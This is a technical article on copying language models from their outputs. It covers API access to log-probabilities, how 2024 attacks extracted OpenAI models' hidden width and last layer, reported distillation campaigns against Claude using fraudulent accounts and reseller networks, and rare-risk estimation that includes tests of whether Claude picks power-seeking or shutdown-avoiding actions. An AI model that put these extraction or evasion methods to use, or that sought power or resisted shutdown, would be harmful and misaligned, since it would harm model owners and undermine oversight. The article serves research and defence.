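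Ordinary distillation probably wouldn't benefit from this, because gradient descent has trouble even with noiseless parity. Nothing suggests that everyday text from a language model hides much that resembles noisy parity, either. Efficient training on samples can copy much of a real teacher's ability, as it did for the students trained on DeepSeek-R1's text. The theorems rule out only a guarantee that such training works for every small teacher.

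### How accurate the student's probabilities are

Suppose training has brought the KL divergence from the teacher $T$ to the student $S$ down to a known value on whole texts. The average error in the student's log-probabilities, over texts that the teacher writes, is then at most slightly larger:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\left|\log_2\frac{T(x)}{S(x)}\right|\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,S)+1.07$$

The extra 1.07 bits allow for overestimates, which can partly cancel underestimates in the KL divergence. Large overestimates are rare on texts that the teacher writes, because the student's probabilities add up to 1. The student's probability is 1,000 or more times too high on at most 1 in 1,000 of these texts.

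Suppose the student, like the copy in the first section, has a divergence of 10 bits on texts of 1,000 tokens. If the teacher gives each token a probability of about 1/4, a text has a log-probability of about −2,000 bits, and the student's estimate is off by about 11 bits on average. That error is only about half a percent of the log-probability, but it changes the probability itself by a factor of about 2,000. The student can therefore estimate log-probability per token well, but not the exact probability of a long text.

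The same 10-bit divergence is large enough to allow exposure bias. The student's long texts may hardly overlap with the teacher's, and the bound does not cover texts that only the student would write.

Errors on rare texts also have almost no effect on the KL divergence. Suppose one teacher text in a million is in Welsh, and the student makes every such text a million times too improbable. Each of those log-probabilities is wrong by about 20 bits, but together they add only 0.00002 bits to the divergence. Making texts too probable can add even less. If the student gives a total probability of one in a million to texts that the teacher would practically never write, the divergence rises by about 0.0000014 bits, however large the ratio between the two models' probabilities is.

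A training set may contain none of the rare texts. For example, there is an 82% chance that none of 200,000 samples is in Welsh. Access to the teacher's probabilities helps with part of this problem, because the distribution at each position includes unlikely tokens that the teacher didn't write. The student can therefore learn about rare continuations of common beginnings. But it can learn what follows a rare beginning only if someone submits that beginning to the teacher.

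Someone with only text also has trouble telling how good their evaluator is. They can measure the student's loss on new text from the teacher, but they usually don't know how much of that loss is the teacher's entropy. In the three-token example, they would see a loss of 1.280 bits without knowing that 0.123 of them come from the student's error. They can tell which of two students is better, but not how far either is from the teacher. With access to the teacher's probabilities, they can measure the divergence directly by averaging the difference between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities over the teacher's texts.

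What a student can learn from a teacher's text also depends on how the teacher samples. Many systems sharpen the distribution before drawing a token. At a *temperature* of 0.8, for example, the software raises each probability to the power 1.25 and rescales them to sum to 1. The probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 then become about 0.77, 0.16 and 0.07. A student trained on the resulting text learns to compute these sharpened probabilities, which describe the system's output but differ somewhat from the teacher's original distribution.

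If the teacher reasons before answering and the student is trained only on the questions and answers, the student's target is the total probability of each answer over all possible reasoning. In the previous section's example, the answer "12" had probability 0.65 after summing over three reasoning texts. With enough training answers, the student's probability for "12" would approach 0.65. The student would give this probability in a single pass, whereas estimating it from the teacher requires sampling many chains of reasoning. But the student would have to predict the answer without writing out any reasoning, and a small network may be unable to do that for hard questions.

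## Commercial language-model services: what access they give and what it has revealed

A student can match its teacher's probabilities only if the teacher's owner shares them. Developers usually use a commercial language model through an API, a programming interface that takes a prompt and returns the model's answer. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, but as of late 2026 the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic return only text.

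### What each service returns

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers must remove the log-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting that turns reasoning off, so they never return log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have such a setting.

Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, with up to 20 alternatives for each token. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, later asked on Google's developer forum why newer models no longer returned them. According to a reply, this was intended, and log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". A forum reply is weaker evidence than formal documentation, and this one doesn't cover models after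 the 3.X series.

Anthropic offers a compatibility layer for software written for OpenAI's API. *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the layer's log-probability settings as "ignored" and the field for the results as always empty. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request that supplies the beginning of the answer returns an error.

DeepSeek gives the most access of the four. Its *Chat Completions API* offers log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, in both the reasoning and the answer. A test version also lets the customer supply the beginning of the answer and the reasoning before it.

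| Service and models | Log-probabilities | Scores for text the customer supplies | Customer may fix the answer's beginning | Place in the access grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | No documented option | Samples |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Top 20, with reasoning off | No | No documented option | Samples and some probabilities |
| Google: Gemini 3.X (J_Kvt) | No | No | Unclear | Samples |
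| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 | No | No | No | Samples |
| DeepSeek: deepseek-flash, deepseek-v4-pro | Top 20, including reasoning | No | Yes, in a test version | Conditional samples and some probabilities |

None of these services takes a finished text and returns the probability of every token in it. OpenAI once did, by repeating the customer's prompt with log-probabilities attached, but it stopped offering the two together in 2023, as Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) mention in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. DeepSeek's *FIM Completion API (Beta)* can likewise repeat the prompt or return log-probabilities, but not both.

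A DeepSeek customer can still score a text through the chain rule by supplying a longer beginning each time and reading the next token's log-probability. A 1,000-token text takes 1,000 requests, and the method works only if every token is among the 20 most likely at its position. For any other token, the customer learns only that its probability is below 5%, since at least 20 other tokens are at least as likely. Both DeepSeek and OpenAI use −9999.0 as a placeholder for tokens outside the top 20. Adding it to the total as a real log-probability would give the whole text a probability below $10^{-4342}$.

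Companies that host openly available models have less to protect. Fireworks AI's *Create Completion* describes a service that continues a raw prompt, so the customer can choose any beginning for the text. The service can also report which of a model's subnetworks process the text, which log-probabilities don't reveal. If a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone with the hardware to run it has complete access to its probabilities.

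### Prompts, reasoning and sampling settings

GPT-6 Astra and Claude let customers choose the prompt, which is a kind of conditional sampling if we treat the whole conversation as one text. But customers can't also choose the first part of the answer, which the algorithm for low-rank models in the first section needs, so we class both services as giving only samples. If a customer pastes half an answer into the prompt and asks the model to continue, the model receives a different input, so the continuation may follow different probabilities.

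Claude used to let users supply the beginning of an answer. Anthropic's earlier documentation recommended this as a way to enforce a format, although it didn't work with extended reasoning. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support the feature, and Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) announced a workaround for software that relied on it.

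Reasoning also changes what a log-probability means, because the answer's log-probability then depends on which reasoning text the model produced. In the earlier example of three reasoning texts, a service that returned log-probabilities after reasoning would report values corresponding to a probability of 0.9, 0.2 or 0.5 for the answer "12", instead of its overall probability of 0.65. A customer who took that number for the model's overall confidence could be badly misled.

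DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* returns the reasoning text, so a customer can average the answer's probability over several reasoning texts, as the model's owner would. This works only if the answer's tokens are among the 20 most likely.

Providers also control how the model draws its samples. According to Anthropic, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1 and accept only 0.99 for top-p, which normally restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together make up the given share of the probability. If the excluded tokens have a total probability of 0.5% at each position, about 99% of the 1,000-token texts that the unrestricted model would write contain at least one token that the service would exclude.

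DeepSeek fixes some of these settings too. When deepseek-v4-pro reasons with tools enabled, its top-p is always 0.95.

### What score vectors revealed in 2024

Two papers from 2024 showed that next-token scores could reveal facts about a model's construction as well as its behaviour. Both rely on the shape of a language model's last layer. The earlier layers condense the text so far into a list of $d$ numbers, $h$, where $d$ is the model's *hidden width*. The last layer multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights $W$ to get one score for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

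$$z = Wh$$

The table has $V$ rows and $d$ columns, and $V$ is usually much larger than $d$. Every score vector is a weighted sum of the same $d$ columns, so all possible score vectors lie in a space of at most $d$ dimensions, whatever the earlier layers do.

Suppose a model has three tokens and a hidden width of 2, and its scores are $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_1+h_2$. After one beginning the scores might be 2, 1 and 3, and after another −1, 4 and 3. The third score is always the sum of the first two, so all the score vectors lie on a plane, and anyone who saw enough of them could conclude that the hidden width is 2. Log-probabilities are the scores minus a number shared by all the tokens, and subtracting it adds at most one dimension to the space the vectors span.

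Carlini and colleagues applied this idea to OpenAI's models. They found hidden widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and recovered the last layer of both for under $20. Ada has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its last layer has about 51 million weights. They also found the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which they agreed not to publish, and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000.

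In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096, for less than $1,000. Open models of that width often have about 7 billion parameters, but models built from many subnetworks can have several times as many, so width is only a rough guide to a model's size.

Neither result gave anyone a working copy. The last layer is useless without the layers that compute $h$, and even the last layer came out only up to a change of coordinates. If we multiply $W$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and $h$ by its inverse, we get exactly the same scores, because

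$$(WA)(A^{-1}h)=Wh$$

No number of outputs could tell the two versions apart.

The copying guarantee of Golowich and colleagues assumes a low-rank structure in how beginnings affect the scores throughout longer continuations. A small hidden width also doesn't provide this structure, because it limits only the scores for a single next token.

At the time, services returned only a few log-probabilities per position, but customers could also raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Using both options revealed much more than the short list alone. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to make this harder. Withholding log-probabilities alone wouldn't have fully prevented it, because Carlini and colleagues also found slower methods that used only the model's text and the score adjustments. The compatibility layer for Claude ignores such adjustments, and DeepSeek's list of options doesn't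 include them.

OpenAI retired the original ada and babbage models in January 2024, and its *Create chat completion* lists October 23, 2026 as the announced shutdown date for gpt-3.5-turbo. The mathematics behind these extractions still applies to any model with this kind of last layer, but today's strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic don't return the scores it needs.

### Copying campaigns that used only text

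Copying a model's behaviour doesn't require any of this. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive queries |
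| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning with tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

MiniMax's campaign, the largest, was far bigger than the published experiments in the previous section. Its 13 million exchanges are about 16 times the 800,000 examples used to train the DeepSeek-R1 students. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than the 200,000 prompts that Ye and colleagues used with GPT-5-Chat. These comparisons are rough because one exchange may be a short answer and another a long programming session.

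The accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, which is unremarkable for a customer. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of other customers. Anthropic identified the campaigns from repeated prompts, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

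Two of the reported techniques tried to make up for what the service withheld. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A student model can train on the resulting text, but the text isn't a sample of the hidden reasoning that came before the answer. Claude's role here resembles that of the second model in the section on neural generative models, which takes an answer and generates reasoning that might have led to it.

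DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. This gave DeepSeek scores for text it had chosen, which the log-probability settings no longer provide on any service in the first table. A grade measures how good an answer is, while a log-probability measures how likely Claude would be to write it. Grades may be at least as useful as log-probabilities for training a student with reinforcement learning, but they are little help in building an evaluator of Claude's distribution.

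Anthropic says it attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using internet addresses, account data and in some cases information from other companies. It doesn't publish the underlying records, and its post includes no reply from the three companies. It also asserts that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but doesn't measure how much Claude's answers improved any of the three companies' models. Anthropic competes with these companies and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in a large estimate.

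Distillation is common. Fortune (2026) asked where "industry standard practice begins", and Anthropic, in its post, calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" when a company applies it to its own models. OpenAI's API lets customers store answers for use in its own distillation products. The dispute is about permission. Anthropic says the campaigns broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. OpenAI made a similar complaint in January 2025, when it told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek.

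Anthropic has since added defences aimed at text. It says its safeguards block distillation attacks on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, including attempts to extract summaries of the model's reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.2, stored reasoning that a customer sends back in later requests works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. Anthropic also says it is developing ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers, but it gives no results yet.

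### What withholding probabilities prevents

When a service hides log-probabilities, on-policy distillation can't use them to score the student's own text and needs a substitute, such as a discriminator or grades. The probability of an answer can still be estimated by running the model repeatedly, but this is expensive. If the model gives an answer 30% of the time, estimating that probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 230 runs. With Claude Fable 5.2, at $40 per million output tokens and 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer per run, that would cost about $18. The estimate is also for the whole answer, so it doesn't give the student a target for each token.

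In theory, even a short list of log-probabilities would undo much of this protection. Noisy parity has only two possible next bits, so a service that returned the top 20 log-probabilities would reveal the whole next-bit distribution and make the secret easy to find. For ordinary text, training a student model on only the top tokens causes distortion. The student can avoid this by also matching the total probability of all other tokens, which is 1 minus the sum of the top 20 probabilities.

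Withholding log-probabilities seems to protect much less against copying a model's abilities. In most of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, sampled tokens worked about as well as probabilities. The campaigns against Claude also suggest this, since the companies apparently found millions of text-only exchanges worth paying for. But nobody has published a comparison at that scale, so we don't know how much better or cheaper the copies would have been with log-probabilities.

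Withholding log-probabilities also makes some work harder for honest customers. A developer who uses a language model to sort messages into "spam" and "not spam" can read the model's confidence from the log-probability of one token. Without that number, the developer would need to run the model about 225 times to estimate a 90% probability with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The developer could ask the model to state its confidence, but the stated number may not match how often the model would give that answer.

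*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports that Google's service suddenly refused a developer's request for log-probabilities, which the developer was using to run a classifier. Another developer in the thread said that log-probabilities had stopped working on Gemini 2.5 as well, although the user J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* describes almost a year of intermittent access. OpenAI's customers can still get log-probabilities by switching to a model that runs without reasoning, but they then give up the stronger models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, older alternatives without reasoning, are due to shut down on January 14, 2027.

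Customers who see only text also lose a way to check what they are buying. The space that contains a model's score vectors depends on its last layer, so it works as a kind of signature. Finlayson and colleagues showed that customers could use it to detect when a provider had changed the model behind a service, and argued that the leak was therefore partly a benefit. Customers can still compare text answers before and after a suspected change, but they need many more samples to notice a small difference.

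## What a copied language model can be used for with and without likelihoods

Answering questions, drafting letters, writing code and making training data for other models require only samples. Users judge the text by reading it, or the code by running it, without needing to know how probable it was. Researchers also use language models just to generate text, and a copy that wrote equally good text could have done this in the following two studies. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had Grok-3 reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times.

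Both teams then measured how particular models responded to these prompts, which required likelihoods, the probabilities that a model assigns to particular texts. A student trained only on a teacher's text can also compute likelihoods, and on average these are fairly accurate estimates of the teacher's likelihoods for text the teacher generates. That is enough for uses that only need a model that predicts text well. Other uses concern the original model itself, so errors in the copy's probabilities become errors in the result.

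### Lossless compression

Lossless compression encodes a text in fewer bits so that the receiver can restore it exactly. With a language model, the usual method is arithmetic coding. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each token, it divides the current interval among all possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities and keeps the actual token's part.

Suppose three tokens always have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the text starts with token 1, the interval shrinks to 0–0.7, and if token 2 comes next, it shrinks to 0.49–0.63. The sender can send the bits 100, which stand for the range 0.5–0.625, because that range lies inside the final interval. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions and recovers both tokens. The final interval's width is the text's probability, 0.14, and $\log_2(1/0.14)$ is about 2.8, so three bits is close to the ideal.

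In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia this way. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. The model takes up about 14 gigabytes, so this saves space only if the receiver already has the model or uses it for much more data. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% and speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG and 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. Compression therefore needs a good evaluator, but the evaluator doesn't have to compute the probabilities of any particular model.

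If we compress a model's text with a copy of that model, the average number of extra bits, compared with using the original, is the copy's KL divergence from the original. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how much a closer match reduces the compressed size. They compressed conversations between people and chatbots with Mistral 7B, then with versions fine-tuned on conversations about a single topic. Fine-tuning on the right topic halved the compressed size, from 18% to 9% of the size under a plain code that uses about 15 bits per token, which saves about 1.3 bits per token. Fine-tuning on the wrong topic still reduced it to 13%. The fine-tuned versions learned from text alone, without another model's probabilities.

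However, the sender's and receiver's probabilities must match almost exactly. In *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, Adler and Tang (2026) compressed 150 short files with Llama 3.1 on one MacBook and tried to restore them with the same model on another. Slight rounding differences between the machines made ordinary arithmetic coding fail on every file.

Their own method rounds the probabilities to a shared grid and sends an extra bit to specify how to round each one. With a large enough allowance for differences, it restored all the files. But at that setting, compressed Wikipedia text grew from 7.8% to 24.9% of the original size, still smaller than the 35.6% achieved by cmix, one of the best traditional compressors.

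For compression, samples could replace probabilities only in principle. If the sender and receiver used the same random seed to generate an endless list of texts, the sender could transmit a text's position in the list. That number would be about as short as the text's arithmetic code. But a text with probability $2^{-2000}$ would typically first appear after about $2^{2000}$ entries, far too many to generate.

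### Detecting machine-written text

Language models usually assign higher probabilities to the tokens of machine-written text than to those of human text. A simple detector therefore calculates the average negative log probability per token and flags texts with a low average. But the detector has no access to the prompt. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, the answer's tokens are so improbable that a simple detector classifies it as human writing.

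Their detector, Binoculars, divides the text's surprise by the surprise we would expect from a machine at the same positions:

$$B=\frac{-\sum_i\log q_i(x_i)}{-\sum_i\sum_a p_i(a)\log q_i(a)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the next-token probabilities of two closely related models, Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct. Suppose that at some position $q$ gives three tokens probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while $p$ gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The expected surprise is 1.28 bits. The first token has a surprise of 1 bit, so it lowers the score if it appears in the text, while the third has a surprise of 2.32 bits and would raise it.

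Binoculars classifies a text as machine-written if its score is below 0.901, and the capybara text scored 0.73. The detector caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000. Its probabilities came from the Falcon models, which had not written any of those texts, so it worked with substitutes for ChatGPT's own probabilities.

Other studies disagree about how close the substitute should be to the source model. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) found that small, partly trained models were the best general detectors, and that it wasn't critical for the detector to match the model that wrote the text in size or training data. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) still uses GPT-2, an old and small model, to score text from ChatGPT and Claude. But *kNNProxy* (2026) reports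 that detection remains strong only when the scoring model's distribution is close to the source model's.

*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) tests a detector that uses Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to score text from six far larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the detector did only 3 to 7 points worse on the four closed models than on the two open ones. This is weaker evidence for using substitute models than it seems, because Qwen2-0.5B was a substitute for the open models too. The comparison doesn't show how well the detector would work with probabilities from the model that wrote the text. The detector also analyses the text's meaning, so its accuracy may not come entirely from the probabilities.

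A copy may be a better scorer than an unrelated model. *kNNProxy* describes a method called DALD that fine-tunes the scoring model on text from a stronger model such as GPT-4, in effect making a partial copy from samples and using its probabilities. Chen and Khisti (2025), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, instead accept the mismatch between the scoring model and the model that wrote the text. They compare how surprise changes from token to token with the patterns in known human and machine texts.

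Developers can also detect machine-written text without likelihoods by training a classifier on examples of human and machine writing. But according to *kNNProxy*, such classifiers often do noticeably worse on unfamiliar topics and on text from models whose writing wasn't in the training examples.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

A model usually gives texts from its training data a higher probability than similar texts outside it. The simplest test of whether a text was in the training data, as *Win-k* (2025) describes it, compares the model's loss on the text (the average negative log-probability per token) with a threshold. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) lists two refinements. One subtracts the loss of a reference model, so that a text isn't flagged just because it is easy to predict. The other, Min-K%, averages the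 loss over only the least probable tokens.

Likelihoods often give only a faint signal of whether a text was in the training data. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the plain loss ranked a training text above a text from outside the training data 57.9% of the time and Min-K% did so 58.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the outside texts, the loss test identified only 2.2% of the training texts. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, describe the tests that need less computation as brittle. They applied a much stronger test, which involves training many reference models, to models with up to a billion parameters.

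Testing whether a text was in the original model's training data requires the original's own probabilities. The copy was trained on the original's outputs, which may not include the text. Even if the original memorized the text, the copy can learn it only if some of it appeared in those outputs. A copy that is accurate on ordinary text could therefore show no sign of the memorization. But the copy could still serve as the reference model, because a text to which the original assigns a much higher probability than the copy does is a good candidate for training data.

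A model also gives a high probability to text it wrote itself. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) warns that training-data tests can mistake machine-written text for training text. Someone who used a copy's writing as examples of unseen text could therefore get badly misleading results.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) tests, without log-probabilities, whether a text was in a model's training data. It samples completions from the model and checks how many short word sequences they share with the text. This method can detect only what the model is reasonably likely to write.

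### Ranking fixed answers

An evaluator can use likelihoods to rank ready-made answers without generating any of them. If the answers are labeled A, B, C and D, we only need the probability of each letter after the question. For full sentences, we add up the log-probabilities of the tokens and decide how to account for length. A three-token answer with 1 bit of surprise per token has a total of 3 bits, and a ten-token answer with 0.5 bits per token has a total of 5. The short answer is more probable as a whole, even though the long one is more probable per token.

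We can use any good evaluator to find the best answer. But if we use a copy to predict which answer the original would choose, the copy's errors matter most when the choice is close. If the original gives A a probability of 52% and B 48%, their log probabilities differ by only 0.12 bits, so a copy whose error in this difference is larger than that in B's favor will pick B.

To learn what a particular model would choose, Jones and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible actions, one of which would increase the model's power, keep it from being switched off, or move its weights elsewhere. They then read the probability of that choice under each of the 100,000 sets of instructions. Repeated sampling would also have worked for answers this short, but it would have taken dozens or hundreds of runs per question instead of one.

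### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding makes a large model faster without changing the distribution of its output. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single run, which is much quicker than generating them one by one. If the large model gives a proposed token probability $p$ and the draft model gives it $q$, the system accepts the token with probability $\min(1,p/q)$. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which $p$ is greater than $q$, with probability proportional to $p-q$.

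If a large model assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a draft model assigns them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the system always accepts token 1 when the draft model proposes it, accepts token 2 two thirds of the time and accepts token 3 half the time. It rejects 20% of proposals and replaces each with token 1. Token 1 then appears with probability $0.5+0.2=0.7$, and tokens 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, exactly as under the large model. If the acceptance rate stays at 80% and the draft model proposes four tokens at a time, each run of the large model yields an average of about 3.4 tokens.

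A copy is a natural choice of draft model for speculative decoding. Its errors only cause more rejections, because the original model's probabilities determine the final output distribution. The acceptance rate is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions, so even a poor copy may save some time.

The system could also work with samples from the original, drawing the original's next token at each position and continuing for as long as these tokens matched the draft. The output would still be exact, but in the example the two tokens would match only 43% of the time, and each run would yield about 1.7 tokens. Either way, the original has to check several positions at once, so the method is mainly useful to whoever runs the original.

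### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves too far from a reference model, usually the version from before this training. The goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for an answer $y$, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL divergence uses natural logarithms. The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

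Suppose the reference model gives the good answer 10% of the time, that answer earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and $\beta=0.5$. The best model then gives the good answer 45% of the time. If the reference is replaced by a copy that gives the good answer a probability of only 1%, training towards the same goal raises it to just 7%.

This error matters only if the developer wants to stay close to the original. A developer who is improving a copy will normally use the copy as the reference, and can compute its probabilities exactly. With a generator that didn't provide probabilities, the developer would need another method, such as drawing 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. This makes no answer more than 16 times as likely, so the KL divergence from the generator is at most 4 bits. But it requires generating 16 answers for every one the user sees.

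### Estimating very rare behaviour

If a model misbehaves once in a million answers, a test of 1,000 answers will probably miss it, but a service that gives a million answers a day will misbehave about once a day. Angell and colleagues showed how much a small test can miss by giving 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always picked its most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

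Importance sampling makes such estimates cheaper. Instead of sampling from the target distribution $p$, we sample from another distribution $q$ in which the rare event is common, and correct for the difference:

$$\Pr_p[\text{event}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x\text{ is in the event}]\right]$$

For example, suppose the event has probability $10^{-6}$ under $p$ and $1/2$ under $q$, and every $x$ in it has the same ratio $p(x)/q(x)$, which is then $2\times10^{-6}$. About half of our samples from $q$ fall in the event and contribute $2\times10^{-6}$ each, while the rest contribute 0, so the average is near $10^{-6}$. With 400 samples, the typical relative error is about 5%.

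Angell and colleagues get $q$ by altering the target model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. They could estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ with 500 samples, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling would. Their method requires access to the target's weights, and the numerator has to be the target's own probability. If we used a copy's probability there, we would estimate how often the copy misbehaves, and more samples wouldn't correct the error. A copy could still supply $q$ if it produced the rare answers often enough.

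Their results also suggest that these probabilities are sensitive to wording. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request rose from $5\times10^{-12}$ to 0.0015, a factor of 300 million, when Grok-3 reworded the request. Small differences between a copy and its original might therefore also change these probabilities greatly.

In other cases the prompt is rare. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) measured how often small models, with one to four layers, gave a chosen token as their top prediction on random inputs from a known distribution. They chose tokens that were the top prediction for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and obtained the true rates from about 4 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

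Importance sampling did best. It searched for inputs that favoured the chosen token, drawing them with probabilities of the same form as in the KL-penalty formula, but with the token's score in place of the reward. A method that extrapolated from the model's internal activations did worse, but still better than plain sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the search often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens, so it estimates their probability as zero. The extrapolation avoids this but tends to overestimate. Which error is worse depends on the purpose, since an underestimate can hide a real danger and an overestimate wastes effort on false alarms. Their own method, which also uses internal activations, usually did better when both kinds of error counted about equally, but the older extrapolation could do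 better when underestimates counted much more. All these methods need the original model's internals, so a copy that only matches the original's outputs can't replace it.

Jones and colleagues forecast the risk from untried prompts. For each test prompt, they read the probability that Claude would write a particular dangerous sentence. They looked at how the highest probability grew with the number of prompts. In their forecasting model, every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor, where $p$ is the probability for the riskiest prompt. If $-\ln p$ is 20 for 100 prompts and 15 for 1,000, the factor is 0.75, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts is 8.4, or a probability of about 1 in 4,600.

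When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts depend on very small probabilities. With log-probabilities, a one-in-a-billion chance can be measured in a single run, whereas 100 sampled answers would almost certainly include no example of it. Jones and colleagues also sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt, so that they could count any answer containing useful dangerous information instead of one fixed sentence. The forecasts remained accurate, but the experiments had to be smaller because repeated sampling takes more compute.

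A newer method can estimate the probability of some rare behaviour from text alone. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often random prompts make a model write extremely long answers. They start with 1,000 prompts, keep the 100 with the longest answers, create variations of those prompts, and repeat. Each round reaches answers about ten times as rare. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the minimum length rose from 492 tokens to 1,022, then 2,243 and finally 6,000. The estimated probability of an answer of at least 6,000 tokens was 0.00023. The estimate took 3,700 prompts; plain sampling with the same number would have found less than one such answer on average.

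The method works because length is a matter of degree, so a fairly long answer is a step towards a very long one. It would be hard to apply to a behaviour with no near misses. The estimate also depends on how one generates the random prompts. Eshra and colleagues generated them from the token representations of a small language model, and a different small model could change the estimate by a factor of up to 100. They therefore recommend the method for comparing models and don't treat the estimates as real-world rates.

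### A copy that is right on average and wrong about one text

Suppose a copy has an average KL divergence of 0.05 bits per token from its original. On one kind of request, the original writes a certain dangerous answer with a probability of one in a million, but the copy writes it with a probability of one in a billion.

This copy is excellent for compression. If the original's texts contain 2 bits per token, a 1,000-token text takes about 2,050 bits to encode with the copy instead of 2,000 with the original, or 2.5% more. The dangerous answer takes 10 extra bits to encode, but it appears so rarely that this adds only 0.00001 bits per answer on average.

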